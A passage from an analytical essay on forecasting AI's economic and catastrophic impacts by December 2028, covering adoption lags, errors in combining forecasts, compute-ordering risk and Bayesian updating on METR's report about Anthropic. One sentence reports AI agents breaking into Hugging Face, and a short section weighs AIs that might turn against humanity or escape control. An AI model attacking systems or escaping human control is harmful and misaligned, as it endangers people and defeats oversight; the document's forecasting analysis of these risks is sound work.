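where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With *m* = 12, the top of the fraction is 0.707 − 0.250 = 0.457 and the bottom is 1.040. The fraction is 0.44, which leaves a 56% chance of impact.

Spreading the arrival evenly over eighteen months is generous, because most of the probability belongs near the end of the period. The earlier estimate of 13% for superintelligence by June 2028 mostly came from futures in which AI overtakes top experts by the end of 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. If superintelligence could arrive only between December 2027 and June 2028, the averages would fall to 40%, 16% and 5%.

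The exponential curve also assumes that impact, if it hasn't happened yet, is as likely in the first week after arrival as in any later week. Suppose instead that contracts and approvals prevent any impact for the first six months, but the median lag stays the same. The chance then falls from 25% to 18% for a 36-month lag, and from 8% to 5% for a 120-month lag. It hardly changes for a 12-month lag, because impact must come soon after the first six months to keep the median at 12.

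Alexander's figures on Astral Codex Ten make short lags more likely than an exponential curve does. He gives a 25% chance that diffusion takes less than three years, while an exponential curve with his ten-year median gives 19%. A lognormal curve can match both of his figures, and using it raises the 8% forecast for December 2028 to about 12%. Two forecasters who agree on the median lag can therefore still differ by a factor of 1.5 in their forecasts for that date.

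### Nine forecasts

The other two cases need numbers as well. Assume that the chance of impact by December 2028 is 1% in a plateau and 3% under a continued trend, and that these two cases are equally likely. If superintelligence has a 20% probability, each of them has 40%. With a 12-month lag, the forecast is

*0.40 × 1% + 0.40 × 3% + 0.20 × 56% = 0.4% + 1.2% + 11.2% = 12.8%*

The same sum with other inputs gives nine forecasts:

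| Probability of superintelligence by June 2028 | 12-month lag | 36-month lag | 120-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 23.6% | 11.1% | 4.5% |

In the top right corner, superintelligence contributes 0.4 of the 2.3 percentage points. The rest comes from the assumed 1% and 3%. A forecaster who expects neither early superintelligence nor a short lag should therefore spend more time on those two numbers than on superintelligence.

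The earlier estimates for superintelligence by June 2028 ran from about 4% to 30%, with 13% in the middle. At 13%, the forecast is 9.0% with a 12-month lag, 5.0% with a 36-month lag and 2.8% with a 120-month lag. Across the range of estimates, the forecast runs from 4.2% to 18.2% with the 12-month lag but only from 2.3% to 3.9% with the 120-month lag.

A 12-month lag is much easier to defend for AI doing half of knowledge work than for 15% growth in world output, which would probably require new factories first. The 120-month column is probably closer for growth, and even that lag may be too short.

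### How far the forecast moves

The nine cases all follow one formula. Let *p* be the probability of superintelligence by June 2028, *c* the chance of impact if it arrives by then, and *b* the average chance of impact if it doesn't, which is 2% in this example. Then

*forecast = p × c + (1 − p) × b*

and if only *p* changes,

*change in forecast = change in p × (c − b)*

With a 12-month lag, *c − b* is 54 percentage points. Raising *p* from 20% to 40% adds 0.20 × 54, or 10.8 points, which takes the forecast from 12.8% to 23.6%. With a 120-month lag, *c − b* is about 6 points, and the same change in *p* adds just over one point.

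Two people who put superintelligence at 5% and 40% may think they disagree completely about the next two years. If both expect a 12-month lag, their forecasts differ by 19 points. If both expect a 120-month lag, the forecasts differ by two points, and almost nothing that they plan for December 2028 should depend on which of them is right about superintelligence. (That is true only for impacts that wait for adoption.)

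Likewise, if only *c* changes, the forecast changes by *p* times that amount. Shortening the lag from 120 months to 12 raises *c* by 48 percentage points. This adds 19 points to the forecast of someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance, but only a little over two points for someone who gives it 5%. Better evidence about *p* or *c* is therefore valuable only if the other isn't close to zero.

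For a forecaster who sets *p* at 13%, the formula gives a forecast of at most 14.7%, which would require impact to follow superintelligence instantly (*c* = 100%). A forecast of 10% would require a median lag of less than ten months.

The rule for changes in *p* assumes that *c* stays the same, but news about AI progress often changes both. Suppose a new measurement raises *p* from 20% to 40% and also makes arrival equally likely throughout the eighteen months, instead of only in the last six. With a 12-month lag, *c* rises from 40% to 56%, and the forecast rises from 9.6% to 23.6%. That is an increase of 14 points, compared with less than 8 if *c* had stayed at 40%. A forecaster should therefore consider how news affects the likely date of superintelligence's arrival within the window, as well as the probability that it arrives by the end.

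### Impacts that need no adoption

A cyberattack can cause harm without customers adopting anything, so the lag can be shorter. With a median lag of three months, the chance that the impact comes within the window rises to 94%. Even if superintelligence arrived in June 2028, the chance would be 75%.

These percentages can't be used as they stand, because the exponential lag assumes that the impact always comes in the end. That is a tolerable simplification for a useful technology. For a catastrophe, which people may prevent altogether, it is plainly wrong. The calculation needs another number, *q*, for the chance that the event ever follows superintelligence:

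*contribution of superintelligence = p × q × 0.94*

If *q* is 20%, superintelligence contributes 0.9 percentage points to the forecast when *p* is 5%, 3.8 points when *p* is 20%, and 7.5 points when *p* is 40%. If *q* is 50%, the contributions for the same values of *p* are 2.4, 9.4 and 18.8 points. These values of *q* are again only illustrations.

The exact lag now makes little difference. A one-month median would raise the 94% to almost 100%, and a six-month median would lower it to 79%. For this kind of impact, the more useful debate is about whether superintelligence is coming and whether anyone can control it. If someone expects adoption to take a decade, a change in *p* hardly affects their forecast of economic change, but they may still have to revise their forecast of a serious attack.

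No published number can be used directly for *q*. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, given how much effort companies now put into safety. But his figure covers only AIs that people could no longer stop, and only one motive. It leaves out a criminal or a government that uses an obedient superintelligence to attack others.

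A complete forecast of attacks would also need estimates for the plateau and the continued trend, because AI agents can carry out attacks without being superintelligent, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The forecast of attacks can't simply be added to the forecast of transformative impact, since both could happen in the same future and the sum would count that future twice.

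### Errors in combining forecasts

A two-year forecast needs the probability that a capability will arrive and have its impact within 24 months. People often add the median wait for the capability to the median lag before impact, which doesn't give that probability. Suppose the median wait is 24 months and the median lag is 12. The medians add up to 36 months, so impact seems to miss the two-year window by a year. But if the wait and the lag are exponential and independent, there is a 25% chance that together they take less than 24 months.

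Adding two medians doesn't give the median of the total. If two independent waits are exponentially distributed with medians of ten years each, their combined median is about 24 years rather than 20. Alexander's medians for AGI and diffusion add up to 2044, but in his most likely scenario AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

His quartiles are more useful for short windows. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that diffusion then takes under three years. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

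*25% × 25% = 6.25%*

Readers argued over this number in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One reasoned that anyone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 should accept a bet at 3-to-1 odds that knowledge-work employment will collapse by the end of that year. Those odds are right for a bet on AGI's arrival, but this bet was about its impact. Another reader multiplied the quartiles and got a 1-in-16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030, for which fair odds would be 15 to 1. Someone else got about 6% but wasn't sure that the odds multiply that way.

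That doubt was justified, because the multiplication is valid only if the length of the gap is independent of when AGI arrives. If AGI comes early because AI has begun to improve itself, it may soon be good enough to manage its own adoption. If half of the futures with AGI by 2027 have a gap under three years, the combined chance is 12.5%. To keep Alexander's overall chance of such a short gap at 25%, only 17% of the futures where AGI comes later could have one. But an early AGI would also give firms and regulators less time to prepare, which could lengthen the gap. If only a tenth of the early futures had a gap under three years, the combined chance would be 2.5%. Alexander's quartiles alone are consistent with any combined chance from zero to 25%.

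The 6.25% is also not quite the probability of half of knowledge work by 2030, because it leaves out futures in which AGI arrives in 2028 and spreads in under two years. But it is much too high for December 2028. AGI that arrived at the end of 2027 would have to spread within a year, and the chance of that is about 10% on a lognormal curve fitted to his figures. Multiplying that by the 25% chance of AGI gives 2.5%, or a little more after allowing for other arrival dates.

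Groups can make the independence error when they average their members' inputs. For example, one forecaster might give superintelligence a 40% chance and expect a 12-month lag, while another gives it a 5% chance and expects a 120-month lag. Their forecasts from the table are 23.6% and 2.3%, which average 13%. If they first average their probabilities of superintelligence and their chances of impact, they get 22.5% and 32%, which give a forecast of only 8.8%. This is about four points lower because it ignores that the forecaster who thinks superintelligence more likely also expects a shorter lag.

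*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* avoids this problem by giving each person's view of a scenario more weight if that person thinks the scenario is likely. In the two-person example, the weighted chance of impact is 51% instead of 32%, and the forecast is 13% again. The paper also warns that even correct averaging may not give the most accurate forecast, because a simple average of several people's well-calibrated probabilities is generally not well calibrated itself.

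Counting the same evidence twice can distort a forecast just as much. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability of superintelligence by June 2028, or odds of 1 to 9. METR then reports that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. If the forecaster thinks this finding is three times as likely if superintelligence will arrive by that date than if it won't, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. Days later, the AI Futures Project moves its forecast dates earlier, and the forecaster triples the odds again, to 9 to 9, or 50%. But the new dates were largely a response to METR's finding. With a 12-month lag, the repeated update raises the two-year forecast from 15.5% to 29%.

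It is also easy to count a pause twice. The 13% estimate already allows for a 25% chance of a long slowdown, so a forecaster who starts from it shouldn't lower the final result again for possible government intervention. The exception is an intervention that only restricted how firms used AI, which would lengthen the lag without changing the arrival date.

A simple check can catch some of these mistakes. A person's overall forecast has to be a mixture of their forecasts for each scenario. Someone who gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance, and growth above 8% a 10% chance if that happens, has to give such growth at least a 3% chance overall. The economists' survey included a similar check, which fitted a curve to each person's range of outcomes. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' curves failed because the overall range was too narrow for the probability they had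 given to rapid progress. Some of those failures may come from the choice of curve rather than from muddled beliefs, but even experts who have hours to think can find it hard to be consistent in this way.

### Growth forecasts that assume rapid AI progress

The values of *c* in the table were assumptions. The same survey comes closest to measuring what experts believe about *c*, because respondents forecast growth for the cases where AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents read that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

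Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. Their median forecast for American growth if it happened was 3.3% a year in 2025–2029, with a typical 80% range of 1.2% to 5.5%. For 2045–2049 it was 3.5%, with a range of 1.0% to 7.0%. AI policy researchers and staff at AI companies expected faster growth in the long run, but nothing close to 15% a year.

The three scenarios reproduce the economists' overall forecast almost exactly. They gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and median growth forecasts of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%:

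*0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5% a year*

If economists doubled the probability of rapid progress to 28%, their overall growth forecast would rise by only 0.14 percentage points, because growth in that scenario is about one point higher than the average of the other two. The sensitivity rule implies that when the difference between scenarios is this small, news about AI will hardly change people's forecasts. Something similar seems to have happened in a separate expert panel in February 2026, whose respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

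The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later round of that panel, in which experts associated rapid progress with a doubling of growth in advanced economies. That would be a historic change, but growth in those economies is normally around 2% a year, so doubling it would bring it to about 4%, still far below 15%.

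Models that assume AI can replace most labour give much higher growth. Cunningham collects two. In Korinek and Suh's model, shortening the path to full automation from twenty years to five raises growth only from about 18% a year to about 19%, which doubles the economy every four years. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, gives 30% a year by 2035 at its default settings, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The result of a RAND simulation comparing stylised futures between 2025 and 2045 is much closer to the surveys: embracing AGI-like agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster.

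| Forecast | AI progress assumed | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Economists in the survey | rapid scenario by 2030 | 3.3% a year in 2025–2029; 3.5% in 2045–2049 |
| Superforecasters in the survey | rapid scenario by 2030 | 3.7%; 4.0% |
| AI experts in the survey | rapid scenario by 2030 | 3.7%; 5.3% |
| RAND | AGI-like agents | 3.8 points faster |
| Korinek and Suh | full automation in 20 years | about 18% a year |
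| Korinek and Suh | full automation in 5 years | about 19% a year |
| GATE | continued investment in computing power | 30% a year by 2035 |

The survey's figures for 2025–2029 are weaker evidence against early explosive growth than they look, because they are five-year averages and most of those years come before the scenario's deadline. If growth were 2% for four years and 15% in the fifth, the average would be only 4.5%, well inside the economists' range. The figures for 2045–2049 are much harder to explain by a lag, since AI would by then have been better than people at most tasks for at least fifteen years. The typical economist doesn't expect explosive growth even after a lag that long.

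Their reasons partly explain why. According to the institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists pointed to slow diffusion, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Several also doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That last argument is weak in a scenario where AI and robots outperform people at most tasks, because no developed country has ever had such technology. The researchers also suspect that respondents relied too much on the historical charts that the survey displayed beside each question.

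The survey also has some evidence on the knowledge-work measure. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected people to use generative AI for 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, compared with about 3% in 2024. An economist who expects AI to assist with a quarter of working hours in 2030 clearly doesn't expect it to do half of all office work two years earlier. White-collar jobs would still make up 20% to 21% of the labour force in this scenario, though that doesn't quite rule out AI doing half of today's knowledge work, since the same people could have moved on to new tasks.

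Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect a much shorter lag. In July 2026, their median answer to the question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* was that 3.35 years would pass between AGI and the first year in which world output exceeded that of every earlier year by 25%. An exponential lag with that median, counted from superintelligence, would make *c* about 22%, close to the 36-month column. Only 69 people had answered, and the site displayed a range from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it. Explosive growth could in principle come before AGI, because AI could automate enough of the economy to cause it while still failing the site's test for AGI.

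An exponential lag with a 3.35-year median would also make such growth about 96% likely within fifteen years. Yet in another Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), users gave only a 58% chance that growth would reach 30% in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI. The 30% threshold is higher, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. Many of these users seem to think that explosive growth will either come fairly soon after AGI or not at all.

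Researchers who have studied the question closely are similarly divided. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. According to the economists' survey, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at roughly 50% by 2100, given such AI.

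AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares published estimates of AI's contribution to yearly growth, which run from 0.1% to 30%. It traces the gap to disagreements over which tasks AI can learn, how much institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation. Cunningham argues that the disagreement is mostly about future AI capabilities, not economics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same view, on the grounds that AI researchers usually assume AGI will arrive while most economists don't.

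That explanation seems incomplete, because experts in the survey disagreed about growth even when they all assumed the same AI progress. Differences between economists over what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16% of the total variation in their forecasts of growth up to 2030, while differences over how likely each level was accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Some economists may have imagined a stronger AI than others did from the same description, and the survey may have missed the people with the most extreme views. Cunningham could still be right about published models, whose builders do assume very different kinds of AI. Among economists in general, though, the main disagreement is about *c*, so a more convincing case that superintelligence is near wouldn't resolve it.

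The growth calculation therefore needs the same extra factor as the catastrophe calculation. If there is a 50% chance that explosive growth ever follows superintelligence, even a 12-month lag gives a *c* of 28% instead of 56%. With superintelligence at 13% and the other assumptions unchanged, the forecast falls from 9.0% to 5.4%. The typical economist's answers imply a factor far below 50%, which would keep the forecast close to the assumed 2% however likely superintelligence became.

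## Decisions when the date may be wrong by a year

A data centre or a new law takes a year or more to have an effect, and a forecast can change a lot in that time. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August 2026 the median was November 2027.

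New measurements explain only part of the spring revision. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

Company leaders have made errors of a similar size. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters, especially superforecasters, had expected slower progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. That is a good record for most purposes, but a year's delay can bankrupt a company that has already spent money based on the earlier date.

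### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

In their February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy far more compute if he expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei answered that a company has to reserve data centres one to two years ahead, so early in 2026 he had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that expected that growth to continue could order $1 trillion of compute a year, which Amodei treats as a five-year commitment of $5 trillion.

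| What happens to revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Share of the $1 trillion bill covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 10x a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Grows 8x a year | $80 billion | $640 billion | 64% |
| Grows 5x a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | 25% |
| Stalls for a year, then grows 10x | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

Growth of 5x a year leaves the company $750 billion short in a single year and bankrupts it, even though that rate would be exceptional in other industries. The 8x row is close to the combined growth rate Todd calculated for the leading AI companies in early 2026.

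Amodei says that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the company. On a curve that rises tenfold a year, revenue passes $800 billion only about five weeks before it reaches $1 trillion. The company could therefore be right about the technology and the growth rate, and still fail because everything happened five weeks late. If revenue grows by a factor of *g* each year, a delay of *d* months divides it by

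*g^(d/12)*

A six-month delay costs a company 29% of its expected revenue if revenue doubles every year, and 68% if it grows tenfold a year. A company that plans for faster growth therefore needs more accurate dates.

The example is harsher than necessary because $1 trillion of revenue would only just cover the compute bill. Later in the interview, Amodei describes a profitable company that spends $100 billion on compute, half for training and half for serving customers, and earns $150 billion in revenue. At that ratio, a company that expected $1 trillion of revenue would need only $667 billion of compute, so its revenue could arrive about two months late before it lost money.

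The table uses the same rates to compare one year's profit or loss on three orders. It assumes that half the compute always goes to training.

| Compute ordered | Customers want $1 trillion of service | Customers want $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | +$150 billion | −$50 billion |
| $667 billion | +$333 billion | −$417 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | −$750 billion |

If these were the only two possibilities, the $667 billion order would have the better average result only if the company were more than two-thirds sure of the higher demand. It would have to be surer still if it counted bankruptcy as worse than an ordinary loss. A company that thinks tenfold growth is slightly more likely than not should therefore place the smaller order.

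Patel thought companies' purchases looked too small for Amodei's stated timelines. He said he would happily pay $5 trillion for a real country of geniuses, and that if the geniuses were one to three years away, a company should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest. Amodei replied that nobody could produce that much by mid-2027, and that a company which ordered it would go bankrupt if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead. He also defended the industry's total, estimating that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, that is $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029.

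This answers Patel better for the industry than for Anthropic. Patel guessed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at about $100 billion a year. Amodei said the numbers were too small but wouldn't give others. Patel concluded that someone who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away could take the same position as Amodei. Amodei denied this.

Patel's point still limits what outsiders can learn from compute orders. A company that is sure AGI will arrive by 2028, but unsure whether revenue will follow in one year or five, may order about as much compute as one that expects AGI in 2035. Competition also affects how much a company orders. Patel argued that $1 trillion of compute is worth much more than $300 billion if a rival is buying $1 trillion. Amodei replied that the rival might go bankrupt first.

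### When it costs more to be late

A government that opens an AI testing laboratory a year too early has paid a year of salaries for staff who will probably be useful anyway. If it opens the laboratory a year too late, companies may have built a dangerous system that no outsider could examine. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument for preparing early and the case against taking it too far. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers, and make it harder to use AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument for preparing early can also justify almost any spending, because a large enough catastrophe outweighs any budget.

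A rough test makes the argument less elastic. Suppose a measure costs *C*, is wasted unless superintelligence arrives by June 2028, and prevents damage *D* if it does. With *p* as the probability of arrival, the measure is worth its cost if

*p × D > C*

A $1 billion programme has to prevent about $8 billion of damage to justify its cost at the earlier middle estimate of 13%. It has to prevent $25 billion at 4% and about $3 billion at 30%. A laboratory that could stop one serious cyberattack might justify its cost at any of these probabilities, so its founders don't need to settle on one first. But *D* is only the damage the measure itself would prevent, and that may be close to zero even when the catastrophe is enormous. A badly designed rule that weakened cyber defences would make *D* negative.

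The right time to act also depends on the kind of harm. Sarma and colleagues want security policy to follow demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anybody sells it. Research and training programmes should continue whatever the forecast, since stopping and restarting them is expensive. Policies for displaced workers can wait until wages or employment change, but work on the systems behind them has to start earlier, because better unemployment insurance and retraining may take years of legislation and administration. If the adoption lag turned out to be twelve months, a government that started this work when the first job losses appeared would finish too late to help most of the people who lost their jobs.

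### Plans for 2027 and for a longer wait

Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than a 2027 superintelligence would allow, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He argued that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a great deal, and that past observations are too noisy to show which path the world is on.

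If a foundation that funds AI safety research spends everything by the end of 2027, it has nothing left for a problem that arrives in 2031. If it pays only for five-year doctorates, none of its researchers finish in time for an early takeoff. It could instead spend part of its money on work that produces results within months and keep the rest, though it would then do less than if it had planned for the correct date. Even that may not be enough if superintelligence arrives in 2027. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make such an arrival likely to go well.

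Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations would require planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. Their two examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, so the second might not be far off at that company.

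Reaching it wouldn't establish that a takeoff had begun. Narayanan wrote of Anthropic's figures that delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and that several more steps separate automated tasks from faster progress and recursive self-improvement. He expects people to remain the bottleneck, as they have in software, because they do the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. METR later found that Anthropic's benchmark progress had nearly doubled, which is direct evidence for one of the steps he doubted. The finding doesn't show whether AI can do the work between tasks.

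Sarma and colleagues want triggers to start a reassessment rather than an automatic response. People rarely agree on a threshold in advance, and may later disagree about whether AI has crossed it. For example, Anthropic said it might soon meet its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, but Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought based on METR's report that it already had. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly reviews would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s.

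### Observations that should change the forecast

A new figure is useful only if the forecaster knows which part of the calculation to change. The thresholds in the table are suggestions.

| Observation | What it informs | What would justify a change |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed-up of AI research | takeoff | each generation of models speeds up research more than the last, without faster growth in staff or compute |
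| Time horizon on test tasks | plateau | the horizon takes eight months or more to double, instead of about four |
| Time horizon on companies' real work | plateau in work that is hard to check | it stays nearly flat while test scores rise |
| Growth of compute | plateau, mostly from 2028 | the industry adds 15 gigawatts in 2027 instead of Amodei's 30 to 40 |
| Output of firms that use AI | adoption lag | finished output per worker keeps rising after a model's release |
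| Time from a model's release to wide use | adoption lag | large firms take up each new model in fewer months than the last |

Measured research speed-up is the most direct evidence about a takeoff, especially whether it is growing. A steady 2x would continue the trend at a higher speed, but a rise from 2x to 3x and then 5x in successive half-years would suggest that each improvement was helping to produce the next.

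Time horizons are better for detecting a plateau, though METR's present tests can't show one above 16 hours. Naam found a gap between test tasks and real work at OpenAI that was widening by the month. If it continues to widen, a forecaster should lower the probability of AI that outperforms top experts at everything, even if AI is still getting better at tasks that a computer can mark. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also proposed using perplexity, which doesn't depend on marked tasks. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Perplexity could keep falling after a test with a maximum score had become useless, but OpenAI's figures are for base models, which haven't yet been trained to reason, so they would miss much of the recent progress.

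Compute orders give the earliest warning because companies place them far ahead. A fall in orders during 2027 would slow capability progress mainly in 2028 and 2029, so it should change a five-year forecast more than a forecast for December 2028.

Firm-level output is the hardest measure to interpret, because a better model and a better-organised firm both raise it. The time from a model's release to its wide use is somewhat easier to interpret. If large firms took twelve months to put one model into daily use and four months for its successor, adoption would be getting faster. But that wouldn't show that the firms had reorganised, so the lag to transformative impact could remain much longer than four months.

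### How much one piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a forecaster's probability of a fast takeoff. The forecaster estimates how likely the evidence would be if a fast takeoff were coming, and how likely it would be otherwise. The ratio of these two probabilities is the strength of the evidence.

Suppose the starting probability of a fast takeoff is 20%, and a new measurement has a 60% chance of appearing if one is coming and a 20% chance if not. The evidence is three times likelier under a takeoff, and the new probability is

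*(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%*

The evidence raises the odds of a takeoff from 1:4 to 3:4. A takeoff is still less likely than not, because it started out unlikely.

Self-reported evidence should get a smaller ratio because engineers who enjoy a new tool may say that it has made them far more productive whether or not a takeoff is near. If such answers have a 90% chance of appearing before a takeoff and a 60% chance otherwise, the ratio is only 1.5, which raises a 20% probability to 27%. Surveys with the larger samples and finer answer options that METR recommended to Anthropic could raise the ratio.

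Outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. METR says much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics also question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. Cotra, who found the report alarming, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

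Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, in which case the earlier 60% and 20% apply. Otherwise, the report had a 40% chance of appearing whether or not a takeoff was coming. Averaging the two cases gives the report a 50% chance of appearing with a takeoff and a 30% chance without one. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7, and the probability of a takeoff rises from 20% to 29% instead of 43%. If Anthropic later published the data and independent researchers reached the same conclusion, the forecaster could apply the full ratio of 3 to the original 20%, not the 29%.
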